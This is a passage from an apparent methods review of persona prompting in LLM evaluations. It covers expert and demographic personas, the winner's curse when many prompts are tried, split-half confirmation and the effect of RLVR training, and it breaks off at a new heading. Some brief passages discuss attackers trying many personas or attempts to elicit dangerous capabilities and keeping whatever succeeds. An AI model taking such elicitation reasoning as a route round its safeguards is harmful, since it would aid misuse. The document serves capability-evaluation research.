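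The later GPT-4 Turbo was less affected, but 5 of the 12 personas tried on it still scored significantly differently from "a human". On GPT-3.5, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues found that adding a relevant profession, such as "a physically disabled historian" for history questions, greatly reduced the gap. The profession offset a loss caused by the rest of the persona, so this result is not evidence for expert personas. The "human" persona scored about the same as no persona, so role instructions did not lower scores by themselves.

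### Personas and code

Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, tested newer models on harder work. They gave two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, 1,055 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and ran the resulting programs against hidden tests. The prompts told the model it was assisting a developer, whose nationality, gender and experience varied across 18 personas. Because these personas described the user rather than the model, the study measures the effect of irrelevant context and provides little evidence about the effect of telling a model that it is an expert programmer.

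Gemini solved 67.6% of the problems with the neutral prompt and about 66% on average with the personas. All 18 personas, including those described as senior developers, scored below the neutral prompt, but only one difference was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. That persona was a junior, non-binary developer from India, with which the model solved 64.0%.

GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, appeared to gain from the personas, but the neutral prompt had more missing responses, which counted as failures. The model solved 36.7% of all 1,055 problems with the neutral prompt and an average of 41.2% with the personas, and all 18 gains were significant. Many of its responses hit the output limit before it had finished reasoning. After some retries, 275 responses were still missing for the neutral prompt, compared with about 203 per persona.

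Among the responses the model completed, about 50% were correct with the neutral prompt and about 51% with the personas. Even this comparison is imperfect, because most of the missing responses were to hard problems and the completed sets differed between conditions. A fair test would use only problems completed in both conditions, or a limit high enough for the model to finish. Still, most of the 4.5-point gain seems to come from missing responses. If a persona did help the model finish within the limit, a higher limit might do the same.

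### Could the tests have hidden a gain?

A defender of expert personas could reply that many of these tests gave the personas little chance to help. If a model can answer only with a number, the persona has no explanation to improve. If the model already answers most questions correctly, few errors remain to fix. And a five-word persona may not be enough to change how the model works.

The point about short answers applies to the 2024 version of Zheng and colleagues' study, in which they told most models to reply with only the option number. That left little room for a persona to help by changing the model's reasoning. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not limit models to a single letter, and their mathematics tasks were not multiple choice, but they still found small average effects. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, which used open-ended questions, also found only small overall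 differences. Short answers may hide some gains, but these studies did not find large gains when models could answer at greater length.

Results from Zhuang and colleagues can be used to check whether high baselines are the cause. They tested six models with and without an instruction to answer as an expert in the subject, and took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first without the persona and then with the English-language version. MMLU-Redux is a re-checked portion of MMLU.

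| Model | MMLU-Redux | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.8 → 46.7 | 58.8 → 58.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.9 → 52.4 | 61.1 → 61.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.6 → 75.4 | 75.6 → 75.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.4 → 76.7 | 78.2 → 78.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.8 → 81.0 | 82.2 → 82.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.4 → 85.2 | 84.1 → 85.6 |

The strongest model gained most, which is the opposite of what we would expect if high baselines were limiting the gains. Its 1.8-point gain on MMLU-Redux removed about 11% of its errors. This is one of the better results for expert personas, and it came from a short persona on a test without written reasoning.

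The gain is also fragile. It vanished when Zhuang and colleagues wrote the persona in Chinese, with Qwen3 32B scoring 83.4% on MMLU-Redux and 83.8% on MMLU. They did not compare the persona with neutral text or with experts in other fields, so it is hard to attribute the gain to expertise. Still, the gain grew with model size in the Qwen3 family, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models did better with tailored expert personas, though not with handwritten ones. Evaluators of much larger models should therefore test a persona rather than assume it does nothing.

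Longer personas have had mixed results. Zhuang and colleagues took seven subjects on which a simple persona had lowered Qwen3 4B's score and tried two longer, more detailed versions. In college physics, the loss shrank from 7% to 4% and then to zero. In anatomy, it shrank from 9% to 4% and stayed there. In human ageing, the middle version removed a 4% loss, but the longest brought back a 3% loss. Only business ethics and accounting ended above the baseline, by 2% and 1%.

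These improvements are probably overstated. The researchers chose subjects where the simple persona had done badly, and some of those bad results would have been due to chance, so almost any new prompt would look better on average. In a fair test, they would choose the subjects before looking at any scores, or include those where the simple persona had done well.

The reply is more persuasive about conditions nobody has tested. None of these studies tested a carefully written expert persona on a frontier reasoning model doing a long task with tools. The questions were also mostly harmless, so a persona that made a model more willing to discuss dangerous subjects would have had little chance to raise the model's score.

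### What gain to expect

Evaluators can reasonably start by expecting a plain expert persona to add zero to two percentage points on questions with right answers, though there is a real chance of a small loss. Most evaluations could not detect a gain that small.

An evaluator can estimate what a test is able to detect. Suppose the model answers n questions with and without the persona. Let b be the number it gets right only with the persona and c the number it gets right only without it. Questions with the same result both times cancel out, so:

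gain = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

In the one significant result for Gemini, 40 problems went from wrong to right (b) and 78 went from right to wrong (c), out of 1,055 (n). That is a net loss of 3.6 points, with a standard error of about 1 point. The result changed on about 11% of the problems.

If 11% of results also changed on a 300-question test, the standard error would be about 1.9 points. The persona would need to add about 5.4 points for the test to have an 80% chance of finding a significant gain. Finding a gain of 1.5 points with the same reliability would take about 3,900 questions. So if 300 questions show no significant difference, the persona may still add a point or two. If they show a gain of six points, the evaluator should read the responses and check for missing or misread answers before believing it.

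The table lists the main results in order of date. It is a selection from a larger literature.

| Date | Study | Models | Task | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Kong and colleagues | Mainly GPT-3.5 | 12 reasoning sets | Question alone; step-by-step request | Higher than the question alone on 10 sets, partly by triggering a chain of thought |
| November 2023 | Zheng and colleagues, first version | 3 open models | 2,457 MMLU questions | Question without a role | Gain of at least 20%, absent from the 2024 version |
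| November 2023 | Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues | GPT-3.5 (two versions), GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 70B | 24 knowledge and reasoning sets | "Human" persona; no persona | Many demographic personas lowered scores |
| 2024 | Luz de Araujo and Roth | 7 models | MMLU and other sets | Empty persona; 30 paraphrases of "helpful assistant" | Empty persona ranked first overall on MMLU |
| October 2024 | Zheng and colleagues, second version | 9 open models | 2,410 MMLU questions | Same prompt without a persona | None of 162 personas significantly better |
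| August 2025 | Luz de Araujo and colleagues | 9 open models | 27 tasks | No persona | Experts neutral or helpful on 78% to 100% of tasks; irrelevant details cost up to almost 30 points |
| September 2026 | Zhuang and colleagues | 6 open models | MMLU and MMLU-Redux | Question alone | From a 1.5-point loss to a 1.8-point gain |
| September 2026 | Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-120B | 1,055 programming problems | Neutral prompt | Small losses for Gemini; gains for GPT-OSS distorted by missing responses |
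| October 2026 | Khan and colleagues | 20 models | 7 benchmarks | Question alone; step-by-step request | Best role beat both controls in about two-thirds of cases; answer extraction probably inflated the largest gain |

### Which personas deserve a trial

The best persona to try is a plain expert in the branch of the subject the questions cover. For a set of mechanics problems, "You are an expert in classical mechanics" is better than "You are an expert in physics", because focused experts did better than broad ones in the largest comparison. The evaluator should write the persona from the description of the test, before seeing any scores, and use the same sentence for every question.

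A broad expert is worth running alongside it, since most users would try that persona. Comparing the two shows whether the extra detail helps. Experts tailored to each question are a lower priority, because another model has to write them and their descriptions can give away part of the solution. An evaluator who uses them should also run the topic-only prompt and say which model wrote the descriptions.

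The persona should not include a name, age, nationality, religion or hobbies, or tell the model to limit itself to what such a person would know. A longer description of the expert's methods may be worth trying once on a large model, but any sentence that explains the task should also be in the no-persona prompt.

Some personas are not worth testing on questions with right answers. Relationship roles such as friend showed an early advantage but no significant gain in the later study, and descriptions of the user brought no clear benefit in programming. Lists of a hundred occupations are also a poor use of a limited budget, because the studies that tried them found no dependable winner, and the more personas an evaluator tries, the more likely it is that one will score highest by luck.

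## Counting a gain fairly when many personas are tried

An evaluator who tries enough personas will find one that seems to help, even if none of them does. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the model's true success rate is 42%, both without a persona and with each of eight personas. The true rate is the average it would get over endless similar tasks. Any single run will miss 42% by a few points, and the typical size of the miss is the standard error:

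standard error = √(0.42 × 0.58 / 100) ≈ 4.9 points

Some personas will land above 42% and others below. If the eight scores are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the highest will on average be 1.42 standard errors above the true rate:

expected best ≈ 42 + 1.42 × 4.9 ≈ 49%

The evaluator would report a seven-point gain from personas that have no effect. Statisticians call this error the winner's curse. It grows with more personas and shrinks with more tasks, as the table shows for the same true rate of 42%.

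| Personas tried | Best score, in standard errors above the true rate | Expected best with 100 tasks | Expected best with 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 47.1% | 44.5% |
| 8 | 1.42 | 49.0% | 45.5% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 50.7% | 46.4% |
| 162 | 2.67 | 55.2% | 48.6% |

*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) plots the expected best score as more of its seven personas are tried. The curve rises, but it would do so from luck alone. Luck also lowers the worst score, so the paper's persona stability score, which divides the worst persona's score by the best's, can make equally good personas look different.

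### A better yardstick than the formula

The calculation treats the eight scores as independent, as if each persona had its own set of 100 tasks. In practice, all eight get the same tasks. If the tasks happen to be easy, every score goes up, including the baseline's, so this kind of luck does not favour one persona over another. Randomness in the model's answers can still produce a false winner, because a language model usually picks its words partly by chance.

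*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A third of the variance in the score then comes from the choice of questions, and two-thirds from randomness in the answers. With the same split, the scores in the invented example would vary by about 4.0 points instead of 4.9, and the expected best score would be just under 48%. If the model always gave the same answers whatever the persona, all the scores would be identical.

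An evaluator rarely knows this split in advance, so it is better to measure the effect of luck directly. The evaluator can run the no-persona prompt eight times on the same tasks and take the best score, which gives the baseline as many chances at a lucky score as the personas had. If the best persona scores 49% and the best baseline run scores 48%, the search has found very little. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check that compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise.

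The extra runs also guard against a baseline score that is low by chance. If the evaluator runs the baseline only once and it happens to score 38%, most of the eight personas will probably appear to help. The average of eight runs varies much less than a single score.

At settings that remove most of the randomness from the answers, eight reruns will all give nearly the same score, so the evaluator should use eight paraphrases of an ordinary prompt instead. Reruns also don't measure luck in the choice of tasks, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. A persona might suit these 100 tasks but not the next 100, and the evaluator can only find that out by testing it on new tasks.

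### How much of the winner's lead is real

Personas are unlikely to be exactly equal, so some of the winner's lead may be genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a simple model of this. Let s be the spread of the personas' true scores and e the spread that chance adds. On average, the real share of the winner's lead over the other personas is:

real share = s² / (s² + e²)

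Sensible expert personas seem to differ by about a point, so s is about 1. In the example, e is about 4, so the real share is 1/17, or about 6%. The best of eight personas would lead the average by 5.9 points, of which about 0.3 would be real.

Hu and Tang had Qwen models write four new versions of their own instructions and keep the best one if it beat the original. In the first round, the measured gain was too high by an average of 9.1 points when the models used 16 questions to choose, 3.2 points with 64, and 0.1 points with 256.

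The curse also affects comparisons between models. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) ranked models on half the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks and rescored them on the other half. The top model's first score was off by 2.38 points on average. Luck probably matters more when comparing personas, because ability varies far more across the models on a leaderboard than across eight sensible personas for one model.

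### Forty questions gained, thirty-five lost

An average score can hide many changes in individual answers. Kim, Yang and Jung (2024) counted these changes in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B on the twelve question sets that Kong and colleagues had used. For each question, the model first recommended a job suited to solving it, such as "mathematician" or "gift exchange analyst". It answered the question with the prompt "You are a" followed by that job, and also with no persona.

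On the algebra set AQuA, the persona turned 15.75% of the answers from wrong to right and 13.78% from right to wrong. AQuA has 254 questions, so the persona gained 40 and lost 35. (Kim and colleagues do not name the model, but its score with the persona, 53.15%, matches one they give elsewhere for Llama 3 8B.)

A paired test shows whether a net gain of five questions means anything. It divides the gain by its standard error, so with b questions gained and c lost:

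z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (40 − 35) / √75 ≈ 0.58

Evaluators usually want a z-score of about 2 before they call a difference significant. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time.

Oracle selection counts a question as solved if the model solved it with any of the prompts, so someone has to know the right answer to pick the right prompt. In the same data, the model solved 130 questions (51.2%) without a persona. Adding the 40 it solved only with the persona gives 170 (66.9%), an apparent gain of almost 16 points from a persona with no detectable net effect.

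A second attempt without a persona could do the same. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering each question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it gets 50% of questions right on one attempt and 66.7% right at least once in two attempts. That is almost the same jump. Kim and colleagues do not report how often the answers changed between two runs of the plain prompt, so we can't tell how many of the 75 changes the persona caused.

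They published the same counts for three other sets. The table converts their percentages into questions and adds the paired test.

| Question set | Questions | Gained | Lost | Without persona | With persona | Oracle selection | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 254 | 40 | 35 | 51.2% | 53.1% | 66.9% | 0.6 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 2,290 | 282 | 236 | 68.3% | 70.3% | 80.6% | 2.0 |
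| Object Tracking | 750 | 136 | 97 | 35.2% | 40.4% | 53.3% | 2.6 |
| Coin Flip | 500 | 20 | 90 | 91.4% | 77.4% | 95.4% | −6.7 |

On Coin Flip, where the model has to work out which way up a coin ends after a series of flips, the persona clearly hurt accuracy. With it, the model missed 90 questions it had previously answered correctly and solved 20 it had previously missed, a net fall of 14 points. Oracle selection still shows a four-point improvement, because it counts a question as solved if either prompt solves it, so adding a prompt can never lower the score.

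The Coin Flip loss is far too large to come from chance variation in individual answers, but it did not recur in the paper's main results, which average three runs. In those results, the persona raised GPT-4's score on Coin Flip from 66.9% to 75.9% and GPT-3.5's from 47.5% to 59.2%, and barely changed Llama 3's (95.8% to 95.3%). Something particular to the run in the table, such as an earlier prompt or a problem with reading the answers, may have caused the loss. A paired test can show that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but not whether a fault in one of the two conditions caused it.

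The three-run averages are also more favorable to the persona on AQuA, with gains of 6.6 points for GPT-4, 1.8 for GPT-3.5 and 4.9 for Llama 3.

### Persona prompts against repeated voting

In Kim and colleagues' method, the model judges which of its two answers is better, seeing them in both orders to cancel any preference for the one it reads first. They report that this raised GPT-4's accuracy by an average of 9.98 points over the plain prompt, and the published version of the paper, *Persona is a Double-Edged Sword* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2025), gives the same figure. Most of the gain comes from one set, Last Letter, where GPT-4 went from 19.8% to 93.0%. The average gain on the other eleven sets was 4.2 points.

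Because this method calls the model about four times per question, the researchers checked whether extra calls alone would do as well. They had the models answer several times and took the most common answer. The plain prompt got four or five votes. The persona prompt got six calls, but the model used three of them to choose the job, which left only three votes.

| Model | Question set | Voting without persona | Voting with persona | Difference |
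|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | AQuA | 70.9% | 73.2% | +2.4 |
| GPT-4 | Object Tracking | 46.0% | 59.2% | +13.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | AQuA | 66.1% | 66.5% | +0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | Object Tracking | 34.0% | 33.7% | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | AQuA | 60.6% | 59.1% | −1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | Object Tracking | 49.9% | 47.1% | −2.8 |

GPT-4's result on Object Tracking is hard to attribute to chance. The persona prompt beat the plain prompt by about five standard errors, even without pairing the questions, and it used fewer votes. The plain prompt averaged 46.0% both with voting and with single answers. So a persona prompt can produce a gain that voting does not.

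The other five comparisons show little or no gain. Llama 3 is the most informative case, because its 4.9-point gain on AQuA became a small loss once both prompts had several votes.

Even the GPT-4 result may not be due to the persona, because Kim and colleagues did not test a plain request for step-by-step reasoning. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, such a request improved GPT-3.5's score on Object Tracking more than a role did. GPT-4's 46% is not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three options, which would make sense if it was answering without working through the problem. The persona may only have made it show its working. Voting cannot correct for skipped working, because a model that skips it will tend to make the same mistakes each time.

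One of their smaller experiments supports this reading. GPT-3.5 scored 65.75% on AQuA with a persona and 65.35% with an instruction to solve the maths question and give a correct answer, a difference of one question. With both together, it scored 62.99%.

Voting is also a weaker comparison than it may seem. Wang, Chen and colleagues point out in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) that with enough votes, a model settles on its most common answer, even if that answer is wrong. If someone can check the answers, one correct answer is enough. GPT-4 might have found the right answer at least once in five plain attempts on far more than 46% of the questions.

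### When one correct answer is enough

Oracle selection is a reasonable measure of risk if an attacker could make the same selection. Someone trying to break into a server finds out whether an exploit works by running it, so they can try eight prompts and keep whatever succeeds without needing an answer key.

An attacker who can try eight personas could also send the plain prompt eight times, and more attempts help a great deal on their own. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of a set of real software problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The fair comparison for eight personas is therefore eight attempts with the plain prompt.

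Personas could win that comparison even if none of them raises the average score. If a single attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

same prompt: 1 − (1 − p)^k

different personas: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

If the plain prompt succeeds on a task 10% of the time, eight attempts give a 57% chance of at least one success. If eight personas are tried once each instead, and one succeeds 80% of the time while the other seven never do, the average success rate is still 10%, but the chance of at least one success is 80%. For the same average, using different personas never lowers this chance. It helps most when different personas succeed on different tasks.

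Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on MBPP, a set of 399 short programming problems, giving it 100 attempts at each. The model solved 82.1% of the problems with the plain prompt and 82.6%, or two more problems, with varied roles such as "mentor" and "innovator". It solved 81.6% with a passage of nonsense verse added to the prompt and 89.9% with varied problem-solving instructions.

The roles seem to have failed because they hardly changed what the model tried. By several measures of similarity, the programs it wrote with different roles were almost as alike as those from the plain prompt, while the instructions produced more varied programs. These roles were not subject experts, and GPT-4o-mini is an old model, so the result does not rule out a benefit from expert personas. But it suggests that an evaluator with 100 attempts should vary the method before varying the persona.

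Oracle selection is misleading when the attacker cannot check the answers. On a multiple-choice test with five options, eight random guesses include the right answer 83% of the time, but the guesser doesn't know which one it is. Someone asking for advice on a laboratory procedure has a similar problem if they cannot tell good advice from bad, and testing each suggestion could take weeks. Even where checking is easy, a failed attack can alert the defender. The evaluation should use as many attempts as a real attacker could realistically make.

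A model can do some of the checking itself. In Kim and colleagues' tests on AQuA, GPT-4 reached 77.6% when it judged its own two answers, against 81.1% for oracle selection. Llama 3 reached 53.5%, against 63.4%. *Persona Switch* (2026) chooses between the plain and role-play continuations at each step, based on the model's confidence in each. If an attacker would have to rely on such a method, the evaluator should use that method's score instead of the oracle score.

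### Choosing on one half and confirming on the other

An evaluator who wants to find the single best persona can avoid the winner's curse by randomly splitting the tasks in half. The evaluator runs all the personas on one half and picks the winner, then runs only the winner and the no-persona baseline on the other half, and counts only the gain measured there. In the invented example, the winner would score about 52% on the 50 tasks used to choose it and about 42% on the other 50.

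Rerunning the winning persona on the original tasks removes the luck in the answers, but the persona may still have won because it happened to suit those tasks. The result is still biased even though the model learned nothing from the tasks. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the bias comes from using the same data to choose a prompt and to report its performance.

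Large differences between prompts usually persist on examples that weren't used to choose the prompt. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), a study of how well models label search results, chose the best prompt on 1,500 documents and tested it on another 1,500. Across 1,000 random splits, the winner beat the baseline every time. When the choice was among 42 paraphrases of one prompt, the winner still beat the original wording in 989 of the 1,000 splits. Choosing a prompt by its score can therefore work if there are enough examples and the prompts really differ in performance. Personas are a harder case, since Zheng and colleagues found that methods for predicting the best persona often did no better than picking one at random.

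The result from a single split also depends on luck, so some researchers average over several splits. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of scoring the best prompt from an automated search, using eleven open models and questions in mathematics and law. Choosing and scoring the prompt on the same questions gave results 0.7 to 0.9 points higher, on average, than choosing it on one half of the questions and scoring it on the other half, over ten splits. Different prompts may win on different splits, so the averaged score measures the procedure of trying several prompts and using the best, not any one prompt.

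Splitting the tasks makes the measured gain less precise. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from a reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. If a persona changes the result on 30% of tasks, as it did on AQuA, the gain measured on a confirmation half of 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7.7 points, so it would have to be at least about 15 points to be significant.

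Averaging several answers to each task makes smaller differences detectable. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, a typical pair of models must differ by about 8 points for a paired test with one answer per problem to find a significant difference. With averaged answers, 2 to 4 points is enough. The tasks must still be independent, so if several involve the same server or passage of text, the evaluator should put them all in the same half and treat them as a group when calculating the standard error. Miller found that ignoring such groups could make the standard error look three times too small.

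When a test has only 100 tasks, evaluators usually do better to choose one persona before seeing any scores than to search among many. They then have no winner's curse to correct for and can use all 100 tasks to test that persona.

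## How a model's training changes the effect of a persona

Evaluators who choose a persona in advance rely on earlier results, which depend on the models tested. Some of the largest early gains came when a role made GPT-3.5 write out its reasoning, which reasoning models do by default. In post-training, developers now also teach models to follow system prompts closely and reward them directly for reaching correct answers. These changes could make a persona matter more or less.

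### Lower scores on knowledge questions

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested six open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had another model write expert personas at three lengths, from a single line such as "You are a mathematician" to a paragraph of about 150 tokens (words or parts of words). On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without an expert persona to 68.0% with the single line and 66.3% with the paragraph. These figures seem to be for Qwen2.5 7B, because the paper reports almost the same baseline for that model elsewhere.

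Results were mixed on MT-Bench, a test with 80 open-ended questions in eight categories, where another model scores the answers from 1 to 10. With long expert personas, scores rose by 0.65 for extracting information from text, 0.60 for science and engineering, and 0.40 for reasoning. They fell by 0.65 for coding and by smaller amounts for maths and the humanities. Each category has only ten questions, and the margins of error are often around half a point, so several of these changes could be due to chance.

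Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. They also report that personas lower MMLU scores more in models that developers have trained more heavily to obey the system prompt. The table gives MMLU accuracy in per cent for five of the models. The last two are "R1" models, which were trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

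| Model | Usual system prompt | Average of 12 personas | Persona matched to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7 | 66.9 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 53.1 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 52.6 | 35.1 | 34.4 |

Llama's 22-point fall is too large to attribute simply to trouble recalling facts. In social sciences, its score fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% that guessing would give. A model that had trouble recalling facts would drift towards 25%, whereas one that chose the same letter almost every time could score 21.8%. For social sciences, Hu and colleagues also used a persona describing a "genuinely helpful assistant" rather than an expert, which can hardly have made the model forget the subject.

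The scoring method probably contributed. On MMLU, the researchers took whichever of the four answer letters the model gave the highest probability, without having it write anything, so a persona could change the score just by making one letter more likely. Zhuang and colleagues also used the most probable answer, but a short expert persona never changed their scores by more than two points, even on a Llama model of the same size.

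Hu and colleagues kept each model's usual system prompt in the baseline where it had one, so the baseline was not neutral. Qwen's prompt, for example, already describes it as a helpful assistant. Removing the usual prompt without adding a persona lowered Llama's MMLU score to 64.0%, so some of its drop under a persona may come from losing familiar text. An evaluator should run both the usual system prompt and an empty one as baselines, and report which one the persona replaced.

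### Any persona helps some reasoning models

The R1 models did better on some MT-Bench categories with almost any persona. These are the average marks for the two models.

| Category | Usual prompt | Average of 12 personas | Matching expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 5.55 | 6.26 | 6.53 |
| Coding | 5.40 | 6.23 | 6.43 |
| Science and engineering | 6.07 | 6.46 | 6.30 |
| Maths | 7.38 | 7.13 | 7.05 |
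| Writing | 7.78 | 7.31 | 6.98 |

The matching expert was slightly better than the average persona at reasoning and coding and slightly worse in the other three categories. Across all eight categories, the two scored almost the same, 6.73 and 6.74. So a gain on one of these models is no evidence that the persona's expertise helped.

Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to the R1 training data, which consisted mostly of reasoning, code and science. They think any long, structured prompt triggers the habits the models learned from that data. The maths results don't fit this explanation well. Maths should also benefit, but R1-Qwen's score fell from 8.25 to 7.55 with the maths expert persona. The comparison did not include neutral text of the same length, which would have tested the explanation directly. The coding gain is also uncertain because the coding baselines have margins of error of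 more than a point.

### Training that rewards correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that produced a correct answer. The program checks only the answer, not how the model reached it. A model trained this way should already favour whatever approach works best, so a persona has less to improve.

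Oh and colleagues put this idea into a simple mathematical model. They treat each response as having a style, such as a careful derivation or a chatty guess, and assume that a persona changes only how often the model uses each style. Training then reweights the styles:

new weight of a style = old weight × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × m]

Here m is the chance that the style leads to a correct answer, and β is the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose β is 0.5 and the model uses two styles equally often, one that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 10% of the time. Training multiplies their weights by about 6.75 and 1.64, so the model then uses the better style about 80% of the time.

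The same reasoning gives a formula for accuracy. If a model with a certain persona answers a question correctly with probability μ before training, then afterwards:

accuracy = e^(1/β) × μ / (e^(1/β) × μ + 1 − μ)

This multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), which is about 7.4 when β is 0.5. A persona with 30% accuracy rises to 76%, and one with 50% rises to 88%, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 12.

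In this example, the persona stability score (the worst persona's score divided by the best persona's) rises from 0.60 to 0.86. The formula implies that training never lowers this ratio, but the gap in percentage points can still grow when success is rare. With the same β, success rates of 2% and 5% would rise to 13% and 28%. The ratio would rise slightly, from 0.40 to 0.47, but the gap would grow from 3 points to 15. Success is often rare on dangerous-capability tasks, so an evaluator should look at the scores themselves as well as the ratio.

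The accuracy formula also applies only if the training prompts contain personas, which ordinary RLVR prompts do not. A persona that first appears in a test may make the model use styles that training never removed.

### Evidence that training selects an approach

A small experiment supports the idea that training selects among approaches a model already has. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do arithmetic with made-up symbols in place of numbers. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of steps, which is easiest by working forwards. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which is easiest by working backwards.

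A model trained on both methods used one or the other at random and got about 80% of problems right. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, it used the method that suited each problem and got at least 95% right. Models trained on only one method levelled off at about 60% or 50% on the longer problems, and no new method appeared during training. A prompt telling the first model which method to use could have helped a lot before the reinforcement learning, but would have made little difference afterwards.

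Selection may also discard something useful. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), a model learned several formats for maths solutions, but soon used one almost exclusively under reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts had fallen slightly by the end of training. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also describes how models without this training often catch up with the trained versions when both have many attempts.

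In principle, a persona could bring back an approach that training had suppressed. That would matter most to an attacker who can check many attempts. None of these experiments tested this. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini varied roles, the programs it wrote barely changed.

### A weaker effect under controlled conditions

Oh and colleagues first compared already released models. They gave each model 16 personas, from a maths expert to a "dumb and lazy" character, and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Qwen3 32B, which had received RLVR, had a stability score of 0.973, compared with 0.930 for Llama 3.3 70B, which had not. The differences were much larger among small models, with 0.974 for Qwen3 4B and 0.704 for Gemma 3 4B.

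Model families differ in many ways besides RLVR, including their data and their accuracy. The smaller Qwen3 models learned by imitating larger Qwen3 models, a process called distillation, and had not gone through RLVR. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) points out that a fine-tuned model's low sensitivity to prompts does not show what the fine-tuning changed. Researchers need to test the same model before and after fine-tuning to find that out.

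Oh and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B in different ways on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They then tested the copies on MATH500 with the same 16 personas, running each persona five times. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Worst persona | Mean of all personas | Best persona | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 28.6 | 42.5 | 46.0 | 0.619 |
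| Imitating worked solutions | 30.3 | 34.6 | 37.2 | 0.805 |
| Imitating Qwen3 32B | 37.6 | 45.8 | 48.2 | 0.764 |
| RLVR | 34.0 | 46.8 | 49.6 | 0.675 |
| RLVR with personas in the training prompts | 41.0 | 47.1 | 48.6 | 0.818 |

RLVR raised stability from 0.619 to 0.675, a much smaller increase than the gap between the small Qwen3 models and their rivals would suggest. Both kinds of imitation in the table raised it more. Imitating worked solutions also lowered the mean by almost eight points, so a model can score high on stability and be uniformly worse. RLVR therefore probably doesn't explain most of the difference between families.

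However, Oh and colleagues trained their model only lightly, with one pass through a set of school problems. The model was also fairly small, and they had compressed it to fit their hardware. Developers of reasoning models use far more of this kind of training, and the effect could be larger in those models.

The table also shows that a bad persona costs far more than a good one adds. Before the extra training, the best persona was 3.5 points above the mean and the worst was 13.9 points below it. After RLVR, the figures were 2.8 and 12.8. Some of the best persona's lead is luck, because it is the highest of 16 scores. In similar tests, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy varied between runs by about one to two points, so luck in the answers could account for roughly a point of the lead, even after averaging five runs. (The experiment has no result without a persona, so the mean is the nearest thing to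 a baseline.)

RLVR also raised the mean score across personas by 4.3 points, so the trained model did slightly better with an average persona than the original model did with its best one.

Some of the losses came from the model acting out its role. When Oh and colleagues told the original model that it was a kindergartener and asked for the distance between two points, it replied that its teacher had only taught it the numbers from 1 to 10. The RLVR version's reply began with the same claim. The copy trained to imitate worked solutions did not act out the role and gave the correct answer.

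Larger models lose less accuracy when given a low-ability persona. On MATH500, Llama 3.3 70B scored 67.5% as the "dumb and lazy" character and 70.8% as a kindergartener. It scored 71.8% as a maths expert, no better than the 72.6% it scored as either a carpenter or a high-school student. The model had no RLVR, so size or general ability can reduce the effect of personas without it.

The benefit did not carry over to programming either. On the easy problems in LiveCodeBench, the maths-trained RLVR model had a stability score of 0.721, compared with 0.741 for the original. The difference could be noise, but it gives no sign that training on maths makes a model's coding less sensitive to personas. On the hardest tests, the stability score was not very informative, because a model that solves almost nothing can score zero with its worst persona however it was trained.

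### Reasoning models told to be children

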